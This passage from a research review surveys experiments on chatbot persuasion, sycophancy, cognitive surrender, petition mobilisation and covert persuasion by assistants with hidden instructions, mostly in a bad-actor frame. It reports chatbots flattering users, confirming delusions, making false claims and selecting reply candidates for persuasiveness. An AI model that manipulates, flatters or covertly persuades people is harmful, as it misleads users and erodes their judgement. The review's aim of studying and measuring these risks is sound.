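| A second model that picks the most persuasive reply (open-weight models) | +2.3 pp |
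| An instruction to persuade with facts and evidence | +2.3 pp |
| Personal information about the participant | +0.4 pp |

The first two rows compare a conversation with a message similar to a leaflet. The message moved people by 6 or 7 points and the conversation by 9 or 10. So conversation adds something, as those who see it as a special danger would expect, but the message alone had about two-thirds of the effect.

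The fourth row is a little unsettling because an update to GPT-4o made more difference to persuasiveness than a tenfold increase in computing power, and users had no easy way to notice it. As far as anyone outside OpenAI knows, the two versions are the same size and differ only in their post-training.

The second model in the fifth row works like a crude version of Rosenberg's feedback loop. The researchers trained it on 56,283 earlier conversations to predict how much a reply would change someone's opinion. At every turn, the chatbot wrote at least 12 possible replies and sent the one the model predicted would be most persuasive. With this method, a Llama model small enough to run on a good laptop became about as persuasive as the August 2024 version of GPT-4o. The method made much less difference to the leading commercial models. To copy it, a bad actor would need tens of thousands of conversations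 with opinion ratings attached. These are expensive to buy, but a popular app could collect them from its own users.

Personal information made the least difference. Giving the models people's starting opinions, their reasons and, in some versions, nine facts such as age and party never increased persuasion by more than 1 point. This is evidence against the common fear that a chatbot will persuade people mainly by knowing all about them. It isn't conclusive, because a year of daily conversation would reveal far more than a short questionnaire, and every chatbot in the study could already respond to what people told it during the chat.

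Hackenburg and colleagues compared eight styles of argument, including storytelling and appeals to a person's moral values, and found that instructing the model to provide information was the most persuasive. They also checked 466,769 of the models' claims and found that the methods that made models more persuasive tended to make them less accurate. Pushing a chatbot to state more facts apparently leads it to make more false claims.

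A study by Lin and colleagues in Nature, also from 2025, found that facts persuade voters too. *AI chatbots can persuade voters*, a commentary in the same journal, reports that more than 2,300 Americans exchanged three rounds of messages with a model that argued for Kamala Harris or Donald Trump, and that the researchers repeated the experiment around elections in Canada and Poland. The participants already had a preference, and PsyPost's *AI can change political opinions by flooding voters with real and fabricated facts* reports that the chatbots were particularly good at softening the views of people who opposed the chatbot's candidate, and that about a third of the shift remained weeks later.

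Participants in the study by Lin and colleagues knew the AI would try to persuade them (Nature Asia, 2025). That should have made them most vigilant, but their views still shifted. However, an AI that openly argues for a candidate is very different from an assistant with a secret sponsor, and people might react more angrily if they discovered the sponsor. The models also made more inaccurate claims for one side than the other, despite instructions to be truthful. An instruction to be truthful can stop a model from making things up on purpose, but it can't supply knowledge the model lacks.

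The advantage of facts may depend on the model. Chen, Kalla and Le (2026), in *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, gave the same information instruction to four models in an experiment with 12,988 Americans. The instruction made Claude Sonnet 4, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Grok 4 slightly more persuasive, but the share of people that GPT-4.1 won over fell from 17.1 to 12.7 percentage points. Nobody has explained this. A bad actor who copied the best prompt from the Science paper could therefore have made their chatbot less persuasive.

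Chen and colleagues also compared the chatbots with a real campaign advert. When the chatbots argued that illegal immigrants should be eligible for the lower tuition fees that state colleges charge residents, support rose by 20.3 percentage points, against 13.5 for the advert. On the minimum wage, the chatbots shifted opinion by 13.6 points, against an estimated 5.9 for an advert from an earlier experiment. An earlier study in a similar setting had found no significant difference between a chatbot and an advert, so the newer models do seem more persuasive. But the adverts lasted 30 to 60 seconds, while the chatbots wrote a median of 614 words and had the participant's full attention, so the adverts may well have been more persuasive per minute.

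### Against debaters and canvassers

A campaign can also hire people to hold its conversations. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) tested models such as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 against several kinds of human persuader on ten British policy issues. The people they tried to persuade weren't told which kind of partner they had, so these experiments resemble the covert-persona route more closely than the others do.

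| Persuaders | Preparation | Shift in opinion | AI's lead over them |
|---|---|---|---|
| 132 ordinary people | None | 4.7 pp | 8.2 pp |
| 87 top performers from a tournament of 1,154 people | About 13 practice conversations | 7.2 pp | 5.6 pp |
| 56 elite debaters, among them 4 world champions | About 8 hours of paid research | 8.3 pp | 4.6 pp |
| 43 of the same debaters after coaching | About 8 more hours, with practice against the AI | 9.7 pp | 4.1 pp |
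| 19 professional canvassers | The list of issues a week in advance | 6.9 pp | 5.9 pp |

The best human persuaders could earn prizes of up to £1,000, and the debaters chose the issues themselves. The coaching let them see what the AI would have written at any point in their old conversations. They used more facts afterwards, but the improvement in their persuasiveness was so small that it could have been due to chance. None of the 275 human persuaders in the first two experiments had an estimated effect as large as the AI's average. Among people who began on the opposite side, 48% of those who talked to the AI ended up supporting its position, compared with 24% to 34% of those who talked to a human, depending on the group of persuaders.

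The AI's advantage seems to have come from volume. Its replies averaged 294 words and arrived almost instantly, while the debaters averaged 54 words and took about a minute and a half. When the researchers limited the AI to human length and speed, the number of checkable claims in an average conversation fell from about 37 to about 12, and the AI did no better than the coached debaters. Across 13 groups of persuaders, human and AI, the number of claims accounted for 89% of the differences in how far people moved.

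The pattern is strong, but it rests on 13 averages, and the slower AI differed from the fast one in length and timing as well as in facts. A long, quick reply may simply look authoritative. Hackenburg and colleagues acknowledge that they can't tell whether every extra claim persuades a little, whether more claims raise the chance of finding the right one, or whether people take many arguments as a sign of a strong case.

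Inaccurate claims were about as closely associated with changed opinions as accurate ones, and participants' sense that their partner had lied or made things up was almost unrelated to the share of claims that were false. Mercier's version of vigilance fits these results poorly, because a listener who faces 37 claims in a quarter of an hour can't weigh them all, and a chatbot can keep producing arguments for something false. The participants might have done better with time to look things up, as people sometimes do in ordinary life.

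In the last of their four experiments, the researchers measured donations instead of opinions. Claude Opus 4.6 and 18 canvassers from the fundraising firm AppcoUK asked people to give some of a £1 bonus to Save the Children, a charity for which the firm had raised more than £800,000 between 2016 and 2023. Compared with an unrelated chat, the canvassers increased the average gift by 6.6p and the AI by 21.3p. Most of the difference came from donors giving more, although the AI also persuaded a few more people to give something.

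This shows that a chatbot can get people to act, which questionnaires can't show. But the request was easy to agree to, because Save the Children is a popular cause, the money had arrived minutes earlier, and nobody risked anything by giving it away. The canvassers were also working by text, and their firm's experience may help much more in person, where they can smile and people find it awkward to walk off.

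### How long the effect lasts and who would sit through it

Some of the researchers asked people for their opinions again later. In the Science experiments, between 36% and 42% of GPT-4o's effect remained after a month. Hackenburg and colleagues went back to the people in their 2026 experiments that September, five to ten months after the conversations. Among the 2,782 who rated the same issues again, the AI's effect had shrunk from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect from 7.3 points to 0.4, which is indistinguishable from zero. Around four and a half months after the fundraising experiment, neither the AI nor the canvassers had any detectable effect on a new decision about donating.

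The effect of one conversation fades, mostly within a year. That should reassure anyone who worries that a single conversation with a chatbot could lastingly change a whole country's opinions. It is less reassuring about unrest, because someone who wants an angry crowd on a particular evening needs the effect to last only until then. The provider of an app that people use daily could also repeat the argument as often as it liked. Nobody has yet tested whether repeated conversations add up, keep an earlier effect alive or just bore people.

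The experiments also provided an attentive audience. Participants had signed up for paid studies, and the conversations with debaters and canvassers lasted a median of 14 minutes. Payment alone does not explain why they stayed. In the Science study, people could leave after two exchanges and still collect their fee, but on average they went on for seven. People who choose to take surveys about politics probably find such conversations more interesting than most people do, and someone who opens an app to check a bus time may not want to read 294 words about the council.

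Hackenburg and colleagues note that online messages differ far more in how many people see them than in how persuasive they are. An app with many users and mediocre arguments may therefore persuade more people than one with excellent arguments and few users. Getting people to engage is even harder on the covert-persona route, because strangers on a forum rarely spend fifteen minutes talking to each other. The experiments provide little evidence about the tainted-source route, because they all used a chatbot that pursued its goal throughout the conversation, whereas a planted web page gets one false claim into one answer.

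### Testing models before release

Developers could run experiments like these before releasing a model, and at least one does. Google published results on manipulation with Gemini 3 Pro in November 2025, in the model's public documentation and in a report under its Frontier Safety Framework, the company's own rules for its most capable models. The study by Akbulut and colleagues describes the methods behind these results. OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta also mention manipulation or related risks in their published model documents. Researchers at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, worked on both the Science study and the contest with debaters, mostly using models that were already on sale. The institute bars its researchers from sharing most of the contest transcripts, partly because someone could use them to train a more persuasive model.

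It is much less clear what result should stop a release. Akbulut and colleagues report how often Gemini manipulated people and how much better it did than the cards, but they don't propose a maximum acceptable score, and choosing one would be difficult. A limit on manipulative replies would be easy to check, because once the automated judge works, no human participants are needed. But in their experiments, the frequency of such replies was a poor predictor of whether the manipulation succeeded. A developer who relied on it could reject a model that annoys people with appeals to guilt and approve one that persuades them with dozens of doubtful facts.

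Article 5 of the EU's AI Act bans subliminal techniques and the exploitation of people's vulnerabilities only where they cause or are likely to cause "significant harm". The EU's voluntary Code of Practice for general-purpose AI also defines harmful manipulation mainly by its results. Experiments cannot measure significant harm directly, because researchers may not seriously harm their participants. The DeepMind team used small stakes, such as part of a bonus payment, and argued that slight harm to each of many people may add up to serious harm to a society. In the invented town, hardly any single conversation would look significantly harmful, so a regulator would probably have to build a case from the pattern across thousands of them.

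It is easier to test whether a model will try to persuade people than how much harm it would do. The conspiracy experiments used an automated method to check whether a model tries to persuade someone of a given claim, and a developer can run it on thousands of topics in a day. GPT-5.2 would have done well on such a test for conspiracy theories. Ordinary politics is harder to police, since many honest people want help arguing for a policy. In the first experiment by Chen and colleagues, all four models argued the assigned side in every conversation. A chatbot that refuses to promote conspiracy theories could still use selected facts to tell northerners that southerners are to blame for problems with their clinic. Testing a model before release also doesn't cover copies of an open-weight model that someone later fine-tunes to persuade.

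## Do people stop judging for themselves? Models, experiments and records of real use

The persuasion experiments measured what people believed after a conversation, which reveals little about how carefully they formed their opinions. People can change their minds after careful reading, or hold true beliefs they have never checked. To find out whether people still judge for themselves, researchers have to vary the quality of a chatbot's answers and see whether people notice, or check whether people grow more confident without better evidence.

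### Agreement that looks like evidence

Sycophancy can mislead people who reason correctly. *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (Batista and Griffiths, 2026) proves this for a Bayesian reasoner, someone who adjusts the probability of each hypothesis according to how well it predicts new evidence.

In an invented example, a user is trying to find the rule behind some three-number sequences and has narrowed it down to two. The narrow rule, even numbers that go up by two, allows 10 sequences. The broad rule, any even numbers, allows 20, including those 10. The broad rule is correct, but the user thinks each is 50% likely and guesses the narrow one. A sycophantic chatbot then offers a sequence that fits the guess, such as 8-10-12. The narrow rule would produce that sequence one time in 10 and the broad rule one time in 20, so the odds of the narrow rule double and the user's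 confidence in it rises to 67%. A second sequence of this kind raises it to 80%, a third to 89% and a fifth to 97%.

The user did the arithmetic correctly but wrongly assumed that the chatbot drew its sequences at random from all those the real rule allows. If it had, each sequence would have had a 1 in 2 chance of fitting the narrow rule, and five in a row would have fitted it only 1 time in 32.

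Among 100 such users, half guess the narrow rule, which is wrong, and half guess the broad one. After one sycophantic example, all 50 who guessed the narrow rule are 67% sure of it. Of the 50 who guessed the broad rule, 25 see a sequence that happens to fit the narrow rule and also become 67% sure of the narrow rule, while the other 25 see one that rules it out, and their confidence in it drops to zero. Average confidence in the narrow rule is still 50%, so the group is no nearer the truth, although most of its members feel they have learned something. Random examples would have lowered the average to 33%.

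Batista and Griffiths tested the prediction on 557 people, who played a similar game with GPT-5.1. Everyone started with 2-4-6, and the rule was that all three numbers must be even. In each of three rounds, participants guessed the rule and rated their confidence from 0 to 100, and the chatbot supplied the next sequence.

| How the chatbot chose sequences | People who found the rule | Change in confidence |
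|---|---|---|
| From a random list that fitted the rule | 29.5% | −56.8 points |
| To contradict the person's guess | 14.1% | −20.6 points |
| To fit the person's guess | 8.4% | +9.5 points |
| As it liked (ordinary GPT-5.1) | 5.9% | +5.4 points |

The ordinary chatbot had much the same effect as the one instructed to confirm people's guesses. A fifth version was instructed to praise people and make them feel intelligent, but had no instructions about choosing sequences, and 11.8% of its users found the rule. Compliments therefore seem to matter less than the choice of examples. But the ordinary chatbot may have picked sequences like 8-10-12 because they are the obvious ones, and might have done so whatever people guessed.

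About 70% of the people given random sequences never found the rule, so the sequences removed false confidence far more often than they led people to the right answer. More people in this group also quit before giving a final rating (16%, compared with 2% of those whose guesses the chatbot confirmed). The game took about five minutes and the players didn't care about the answer, so it can't show how people would treat a belief that matters to them.

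### Misleading someone with true facts

*Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians* (Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues, 2026) simulates longer conversations. The simulated user is unsure whether, for example, vaccines are safe. In each round the user gives an opinion, and the chatbot looks at two relevant facts and mentions one. Each fact has a 60% chance of pointing towards the truth.

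An impartial chatbot picks one of two facts at random, so it mentions a misleading one 40% of the time. A sycophantic but truthful chatbot, talking to someone who has just voiced the false view, mentions a misleading fact whenever at least one of the two is misleading. That happens 64% of the time (1 − 0.6 × 0.6). Each misleading fact multiplies the odds of the false view by 1.5. After hearing 12 more misleading facts than helpful ones, a user who started out 50% sure of something false is over 99% sure of it, which is the researchers' threshold for a "catastrophic" spiral.

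The team ran 10,000 conversations of 100 rounds at each level of sycophancy. When the chatbot always flattered and could invent facts, half of the unsuspecting users ended in a catastrophic spiral. Restricting the chatbot to true facts or telling users that it might be sycophantic made spirals rarer, but neither removed the extra risk. Users who knew about sycophancy detected extreme flattery quite easily but had more trouble with moderate flattery. They were also more vulnerable to a flattering chatbot that kept to true facts than to one that made things up, probably because selected facts leave fewer signs of bias.

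This chatbot has no opinion of its own, and it strengthens true beliefs as readily as false ones. A bad actor's version could choose the misleading fact every time, whatever the user said. By the same arithmetic, misleading facts would outnumber helpful ones by 28 in every 100 replies. An unsuspecting user would pass 99% confidence in the false belief after about 43 replies on average, even though every fact was true. The calculation assumes that the user keeps talking, hears nothing from anyone else and believes the facts are chosen at random. Few people are that isolated, but someone who gets all their local news from one app comes fairly close.

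### Accepting wrong answers

Shaw and Nave (2026), in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, use the term "cognitive surrender" for adopting an AI's answer with little or no scrutiny. They distinguish it from deliberately handing over a task, as people do with a calculator. To measure it, they gave 1,372 people puzzles that have a tempting wrong answer. For example, if a notebook and a pen cost £1.10 together and the notebook costs £1 more than the pen, many people say the pen costs 10p, but it costs 5p. Participants could consult a chatbot that had hidden instructions to give the right answer to some puzzles and the tempting wrong one to others.

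In the first of three experiments, with 359 people, those without a chatbot solved 45.8% of the puzzles. Those who could consult one solved 71.0% when it was right and 31.5% when it was wrong. They opened the chat for just over half of the puzzles, and on those they followed 93% of its right answers and 80% of its wrong ones.

The 80% figure overstates the chatbot's influence, because many people would have reached the same wrong answers unaided. The 14-point drop in accuracy is a better measure, but it includes puzzles that people answered without opening the chat. If the wrong answers affected only the people who read them, accuracy among those people fell by about 27 points.

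Access to the chatbot also raised people's average confidence from 65% to 77%, even though about half of its answers were wrong. People who happened to get more wrong answers were not clearly less confident. Relying on a usually accurate chatbot is sensible, but these participants didn't adjust when theirs was unreliable.

Participants did better when they had a reason to check the chatbot's answers and could see their mistakes. In the third experiment, the researchers paid some participants 20 cents for each correct answer and told them at once whether they were right, which is feedback people rarely get in politics. These participants rejected 42% of the chatbot's wrong answers, compared with 20% in the control group. Yet they solved only 45.5% of the puzzles when the chatbot was wrong, compared with 64.2% when they had no chatbot.

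### Conviction and dependence

People who ask a chatbot about a quarrel with a friend can't easily check its verdict because, unlike a puzzle, a quarrel often has no right answer. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, tested 11 models on posts from a Reddit forum whose members had judged the writer to be in the wrong. On average, a model's replies took the writer's side in 51% of cases.

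The team then asked 800 people to discuss a conflict from their own lives with a sycophantic or a non-sycophantic chatbot. On a seven-point scale, those who talked to the sycophantic one felt about one point more in the right and were half a point less willing to apologise or make amends. They also rated its answers more highly, trusted it more and were keener to use it again. This would suit a bad actor, because the behaviour that weakened people's judgement also increased their trust.

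Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026) found a different effect in a longer experiment, reported in *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*. For three weeks they followed 1,364 Americans, most of whom regularly discussed personal matters with a sycophantic, neutral or challenging chatbot. People with the sycophantic version felt more certain of their views than people with the challenging one, but no more certain than people with the neutral one. Part of the earlier result may therefore have come from the non-sycophantic chatbot Cheng and colleagues used, which didn't endorse what people had done and may have lowered their conviction as much as the sycophantic one raised it.

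Over the three weeks, people's preferences about where to go for advice changed. Most still preferred friends and family, but the sycophantic chatbot narrowed the gap by 0.37 points on a seven-point scale, compared with the neutral one. Its users were also slightly less satisfied with their dealings with others (5.51 against 5.70), although they spent as much time with them. In a separate test with 1,099 people, one sycophantic conversation about a conflict did not make them blame the other person more, which is mildly reassuring about hostility. But friends and family are most likely to point out that an app's claims are nonsense, so consulting them less could do harm even if nobody becomes more certain of their views.

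Ibrahim and colleagues also let 500 people try all three versions without labels, and 54.6% chose the sycophantic one. They mostly said it understood them best or was easiest to talk to. An operator who wants people to depend on a chatbot therefore doesn't have to make it less popular.

### What people do with Claude

Many people already confide in chatbots outside experiments. According to figures cited by Ibrahim and colleagues, 12% of American teenagers and over 20% of young adults use them for personal support. Surveys can measure how common this is, but people can't report a loss of judgement they haven't noticed. Conversation records partly avoid this problem.

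*Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) analysed 1.5 million conversations that people had with Anthropic's Claude during one week in December 2025. Two of the four researchers worked at Anthropic. To protect privacy, the researchers had language models classify and summarise the conversations instead of reading them. The models graded three risks as absent, mild, moderate or severe: that a user would form false beliefs about reality, hand over moral judgements to Claude, or hand over important personal decisions and actions. If Claude failed to correct a mistaken statistic, that counted as a mild risk to beliefs, while confirming a delusion about a government plot counted as severe.

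Severe cases were rare. The most common kind, the risk to beliefs, appeared in 0.076% of conversations, or about one in 1,300. At 100 million conversations a day, which the researchers consider a cautious figure for a large chatbot, that would be 76,000 a day. Moderate or severe risks of any kind appeared in about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle and about 5% of those about society and culture. They appeared in under 1% of conversations about software, which made up about 40% of the total.

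These figures count conversations that could have done harm, but signs that a user had adopted a false belief or acted on one appeared in 0.048% of conversations. Most of these users continued to believe, and some cancelled subscriptions, ended relationships or confronted supposed conspirators. Claude rarely invented the belief. More often the user raised a suspicion, Claude confirmed it, and the user built on the confirmation, much as in the simulations by Chandra and colleagues.

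In a separate sample of more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated, those with a moderate or severe risk received a larger share of thumbs-up ratings than average, as did those in which users had apparently adopted false beliefs. Ratings were below average when people had acted on Claude's advice in ways that clashed with their values, often because they regretted it. A company that relies on complaints would therefore learn about the text messages users regretted but miss the false beliefs. Training on raw ratings could make the problem worse, although a reward model that Anthropic had trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers neither encouraged nor discouraged the risky ones much.

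The rates are less precise than they look. The automated grades were within one level of a human's more than 95% of the time, but that is a lenient test on a four-level scale. If the model wrongly marked one harmless conversation in 2,000 as severe, those errors alone would produce a rate of 0.05%. The researchers also saw each conversation in isolation, so they would have missed dependence that developed over months and any regret that users never mentioned to Claude. The share of rated conversations with moderate or severe risks rose during 2025, but the kind of people who leave ratings may have changed.

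### What changes with a bad actor

Nobody was trying to mislead Claude's users, and the sycophantic chatbots in the experiments weren't promoting a cause. Applying these findings to deliberate misuse assumes that a bad actor can use sycophancy, which normally follows the user's views, to push views of their own. A chatbot that began disagreeing with people to change their minds might lose the trust it had gained by agreeing with them. That trust would also have to carry over from personal advice to politics, which these experiments didn't test.

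Setting groups against each other requires less steering. If northerners and southerners are already suspicious of each other, a sycophantic app can simply agree with both. An ordinary chatbot might do some of this by accident, with no bad actor behind it.

Shaw and Nave's results apply more directly, because their chatbot had hidden instructions to give wrong answers. They also apply when an outsider plants a false claim in an honest chatbot's sources, since a user who doesn't check will accept that claim along with everything else. But their puzzles didn't involve anyone's loyalties, and people may examine a claim about their own town more carefully. The results apply least to covert personas, whose targets think they are talking to a person.

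### Do warnings help?

Noticing a chatbot's bias may not protect people from it. In experiments reported in *Biased AI can Influence Political Decision-Making* (2024), participants discussed political topics with a liberal, conservative or neutral model without knowing which they had. Those who recognised the bias were influenced no less, and people who said they knew more about AI were only slightly less affected. But the researchers couldn't assign people at random to notice the bias, and some may have noticed it only after it had influenced them.

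A warning before the conversation seems to work better. *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (Orchinik and Rand, 2026) reports two experiments with 3,208 Americans, in which GPT-4.1 or Grok 4.5 argued about housing or another political issue. Some participants first saw a short notice saying that language models can sound confident, may present only one side and can have instructions to persuade. The notice reduced the change in people's views by about 48%. Also telling people which side the chatbot would take made no detectable further difference.

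People's general trust in AI hardly fell, so they seem to have discounted only that particular conversation. The warning removed about half of the effect, which falls between the predictions of those who fear conversation and those who rely on vigilance. However, participants read the warning just before a single chat, and they might ignore one that they saw every day. A malicious operator also wouldn't display it, so it would have to come from a school, a newspaper or the company that runs the app store.

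Warning people that a chatbot is biased can also protect false beliefs. DiGiuseppe and Robison (2026), in *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities*, studied 2,144 Americans who held views that most academic economists reject, such as that tax cuts pay for themselves. ChatGPT was instructed to change their minds truthfully. Some people first read that its training data favoured the party they opposed, and saw a picture of OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, with a politician from that party. This warning reduced persuasion by 28% and cut the share who completely abandoned their original view from 34.4% to 22.1%.

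People who read this message wrote more and argued harder, which would look like healthy independence if the chatbot had been misleading them. But a bad actor could use the same method to discredit an honest chatbot, just as the app in the invented town reminded users that the local paper had been wrong before.

A good remedy would make people more sceptical of false claims without making them reject true ones. Neither warning study compared an accurate chatbot with an inaccurate one, so neither can show whether its message did this. With Shaw and Nave's combination of payment and feedback, people rejected more wrong answers and also accepted slightly more right ones (92%, up from 88%). But giving feedback requires knowing the right answer, which nobody may know in the first days of a rumour.

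*AI as Part of Self* (Gutoreva, Tsim and Papakonstantinou, 2026) proposes changing the chatbot instead, so that it has to justify its answers, signal uncertainty and draw on varied sources. The aim is to preserve "source monitoring", the habit of keeping track of where a claim came from. The paper offers no experiment, but researchers could test the idea by giving half of a chatbot's users links to its sources, planting an occasional error, and counting how many people in each group catch it after a month.

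## Experiments on action and on hostility between groups

People who have changed their minds, or stopped checking what they read, don't cause unrest until they act. Most experiments end with a questionnaire, so they can't show whether people would act. A few give participants the chance to do something real, such as signing a petition or giving money. Others measure how people feel about their political opponents, which is the closest most researchers come to measuring unrest.

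### Signing real petitions

*Artificial Intelligence Can Persuade People to Take Political Actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a chatbot could get people to sign petitions that British organisations were already running. Its two studies collected 17,950 responses from 14,779 British adults. Each participant received one cause at random, such as nuclear disarmament, electoral reform, pig welfare or tree protection.

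Participants chatted for about seven minutes with a leading model, such as GPT-4.1 or Claude Opus 4.6, which was instructed to get them to sign without revealing that aim. The control group chatted with a model about a non-political topic, such as recycling or artificial sweeteners. Everyone then had the chance to sign. Signing took a little effort, because people had to open a separate website, enter their full name and email address, and agree to receive emails from the organisation. The researchers counted only those who completed every step.

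| What participants did | Study 1 (September 2025, 8,000 people) | Study 2 (March 2026, 9,950 people) |
|---|---|---|
| Signed the petition | +12.8 pp | +19.7 pp |
| Gave part of their own bonus to the organisation | +4.9 pp of the bonus, about 8p | Not measured |
| Left charity money with the organisation when they could switch it to another charity | +11.3 pp | Not measured |
| Chose the organisation to receive a 25p donation | Not measured | +6.1 pp |
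| Clicked a screen up to 100 times to raise 3p a click | +2.3 clicks | Not measured |

All the figures are differences from the control group. The clicking result is the weakest because it is not statistically significant without the petition on child poverty. The other results were fairly robust across causes and are consistent with the contest in which Hackenburg and colleagues found that an AI raised about three times as much for charity as professional canvassers did.

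The second study used different instructions and some different petitions, so the rise from 12.8 to 19.7 pp doesn't necessarily mean that chatbots became more persuasive in six months. One set of instructions, which told the model to give information about the issue, appeared in both studies, and its effect rose from about 12 to 16 pp.

The control group's chatbot never mentioned the petition, so some of the effect may come from explaining the petition and asking people to sign it, which a leaflet or a volunteer could also do. Hackenburg and colleagues reviewed earlier petition experiments and found that the chatbots' effects matched or exceeded many of those from face-to-face canvassing and direct messages, although the earlier experiments varied widely.

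### Converting opponents and mobilising sympathisers

The second study compared eight strategies: emotional activation, implementation intentions, identity labelling, commitment escalation, anticipated regret, information about the issue, information about impact, and "Mega", which combined the others. All eight increased petition signing, from 16.2 percentage points for information about the issue to 23.7 for the combination. Information about the issue was nevertheless among the best at changing people's attitudes to the petition.

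In the first study, too, the persuasive conversations that changed attitudes most were not the ones that produced most signatures. Across the 15 versions tested (five models, each with three kinds of instruction), the correlation between the two effects was 0.05, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. Across the eight strategies in the second study, it was 0.18. How much people felt they had learned correlated strongly with the effect on attitudes (0.87 in the first study and 0.85 in the second) but not with the effect on signing (−0.15 and −0.16). A developer who tested several chatbots with opinion surveys alone could therefore easily misjudge which was best at getting people to act.

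These correlations rest on only eight strategies, so a measured correlation of 0.18 is compatible with a true one anywhere from about −0.6 to 0.8. The strategies also differed little in their effect on signing, which left little variation for attitudes to predict. And the correlations compare versions of a chatbot rather than individuals, so they leave open whether people whose minds had changed were more likely to sign. They do show that nobody should assume a big effect on opinions means a big effect on behaviour.

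A further exploratory analysis suggests why the chatbots' effects on attitudes differed from their effects on signing. The researchers separated people who had clearly supported the petition beforehand from everyone else. The chatbots changed attitudes mainly among the non-supporters, but they increased signing mainly among the supporters. A check by the researchers suggested that this pattern did not arise because supporters' attitudes had no room to rise on the seven-point scale.

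Conversion means changing an opponent's mind, and mobilisation means getting someone who already agrees to act. Suppose that 30 of 100 people in the invented town's northern district are already furious about the clinic and the other 70 don't much care. Without any prompting, three of the furious people would go to the public meeting. An app that concentrates on conversion might win over seven of the indifferent people, none of whom attends. An app that keeps reminding the furious people of the time and place might get nine of them to go. Judged by an opinion survey, the first app would be a success and the second a failure, but the police would consider the second more effective because it tripled the number of angry people at the meeting.

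This shortens the scenario's chain, because a bad actor who finds people with a grievance doesn't have to change their beliefs before getting them to act. It also means that some reassuring results about persuasion, such as small average shifts in opinion that fade within months, are a poor guide to mobilisation.

This may also explain why chatbots in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026) made people believe a conspiracy theory more but hardly changed the social media posts they wrote about it. The participants all started out undecided, so there were few committed believers to mobilise.

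### Engagement matters more than technique

The gains from a campaign of this kind are limited by how many people talk to the chatbot and how much each conversation sways them. If a bad actor showed a chatbot link to 1,000,000 people and 2% of them talked to it, there would be 20,000 conversations. If each raised the chance of signing by 19.7 percentage points, the average effect, the campaign would gain about 3,940 signatures. The table gives results for other engagement rates and for the effects of the worst and best strategies.

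| Share who talk to the chatbot | Conversations | Worst strategy (16.2 pp) | Average (19.7 pp) | Best strategy (23.7 pp) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1,000 | 162 | 197 | 237 |
| 2% | 20,000 | 3,240 | 3,940 | 4,740 |
| 20% | 200,000 | 32,400 | 39,400 | 47,400 |

Switching from the worst strategy to the best increases the result by a bit under half, while raising engagement from 0.1% to 20% multiplies it by 200. The calculation also assumes that people who choose to talk to the chatbot respond like people who were paid to, which could make the estimate too high or too low. People who click on a link about nuclear weapons probably already care about the issue, so they may be easier to mobilise, or they may have signed before.

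It is hard to say which row is realistic. Chen, Kalla and colleagues (2025), in *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose*, estimated that persuading one voter by chatbot costs $48 to $74, including the cost of reaching people, compared with $100 for ordinary campaigning. But they found that campaigns can expand their ordinary methods much more easily, because nobody has a reliable way of getting millions of voters to chat. Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet*, likewise calls persuasiveness the "easy" part and says that getting people's attention is difficult.

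People don't often raise politics with a chatbot themselves. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026) cites Anthropic figures showing that only about 0.5% of American conversations with Claude in the last week of September 2026 concerned elections or voting, although midterm elections were approaching.

### An assistant with a hidden opinion

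Velez and colleagues tested a situation close to the one in the invented town, where the app already has users. Their assistant could search the web, make images and hold spoken conversations, much like ChatGPT. After people had used it for four weeks, the researchers randomly assigned 3,160 of them to different versions for the next eight. One version had a hidden instruction to argue against the user's view of universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone, whenever the subject could come up naturally. The other participants used the ordinary assistant, and at the end some of them also had a single, openly persuasive conversation about basic income.

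Eight weeks of covert persuasion shifted support for a proposal to pay everyone $1,500 a month by about 1 percentage point, which is indistinguishable from zero. The single open conversation shifted it by 21 points. A more sensitive measure that combined three questions detected a covert effect, but it was about a tenth the size of the open conversation's effect.

The covert version mostly failed because it rarely had an opportunity to raise basic income, and did so in only 3.4% of conversations. After five weeks, two-thirds of its users had not encountered the subject, so the researchers added an economics story to everyone's daily news and suggested economic topics on the home page. Even then, 40% never encountered it. When the assistant brought it up, it typically wrote 54 words about it, compared with 212 in the open conversation. The researchers estimate that people who got the message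 changed their views about a fifth as much as people who had the open conversation, and those who gave the assistant more opportunities to raise it were no more persuaded. Weekly surveys showed no clear sign that the effect grew over time.

Users of the covert version were slightly more likely to call the assistant biased and to think it was trying to persuade them, and slightly less willing to recommend it or keep using it. But they trusted it and used it about as much as the other users did. A company whose assistant argued more often or more forcefully might persuade more people, but it would be easier to catch.

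This is the best evidence so far against the idea that a popular assistant could quietly convert its users, and it should lower estimates of that danger. It applies less well to the invented town, because few people bring up basic income, whereas residents about to lose a clinic would ask about it themselves. Among people whose chats had offered an opening for the subject within a day of the final survey, the covert effect was about three times as large. That comparison wasn't randomised, but it suggests that a recent mention has more effect, and a bad actor can choose when to mention things. The assistant also always argued against the user's own view. Nobody has run the same experiment with an assistant that finds people who are already angry and encourages them to act.

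### Why the sum doesn't work for riots

The arithmetic used for the petition does not work for a riot. Signing takes a minute at home, is legal and counts whether or not anyone else signs. Someone who joins a riot risks arrest or injury, has to be in a particular street on a particular night, and will usually go only if others are going. So 3,940 willing people scattered across a country may produce no riot, even though 40 in one town might.

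Nobody has measured how much a conversation with a chatbot raises the chance that someone will commit violence. The 19.7 pp effect on signing a petition about trees is no substitute, because most people have no moral objection to signing a petition for a cause they support, whereas most angry people do object to hurting their neighbours.

### Chatbots that speak for the other party

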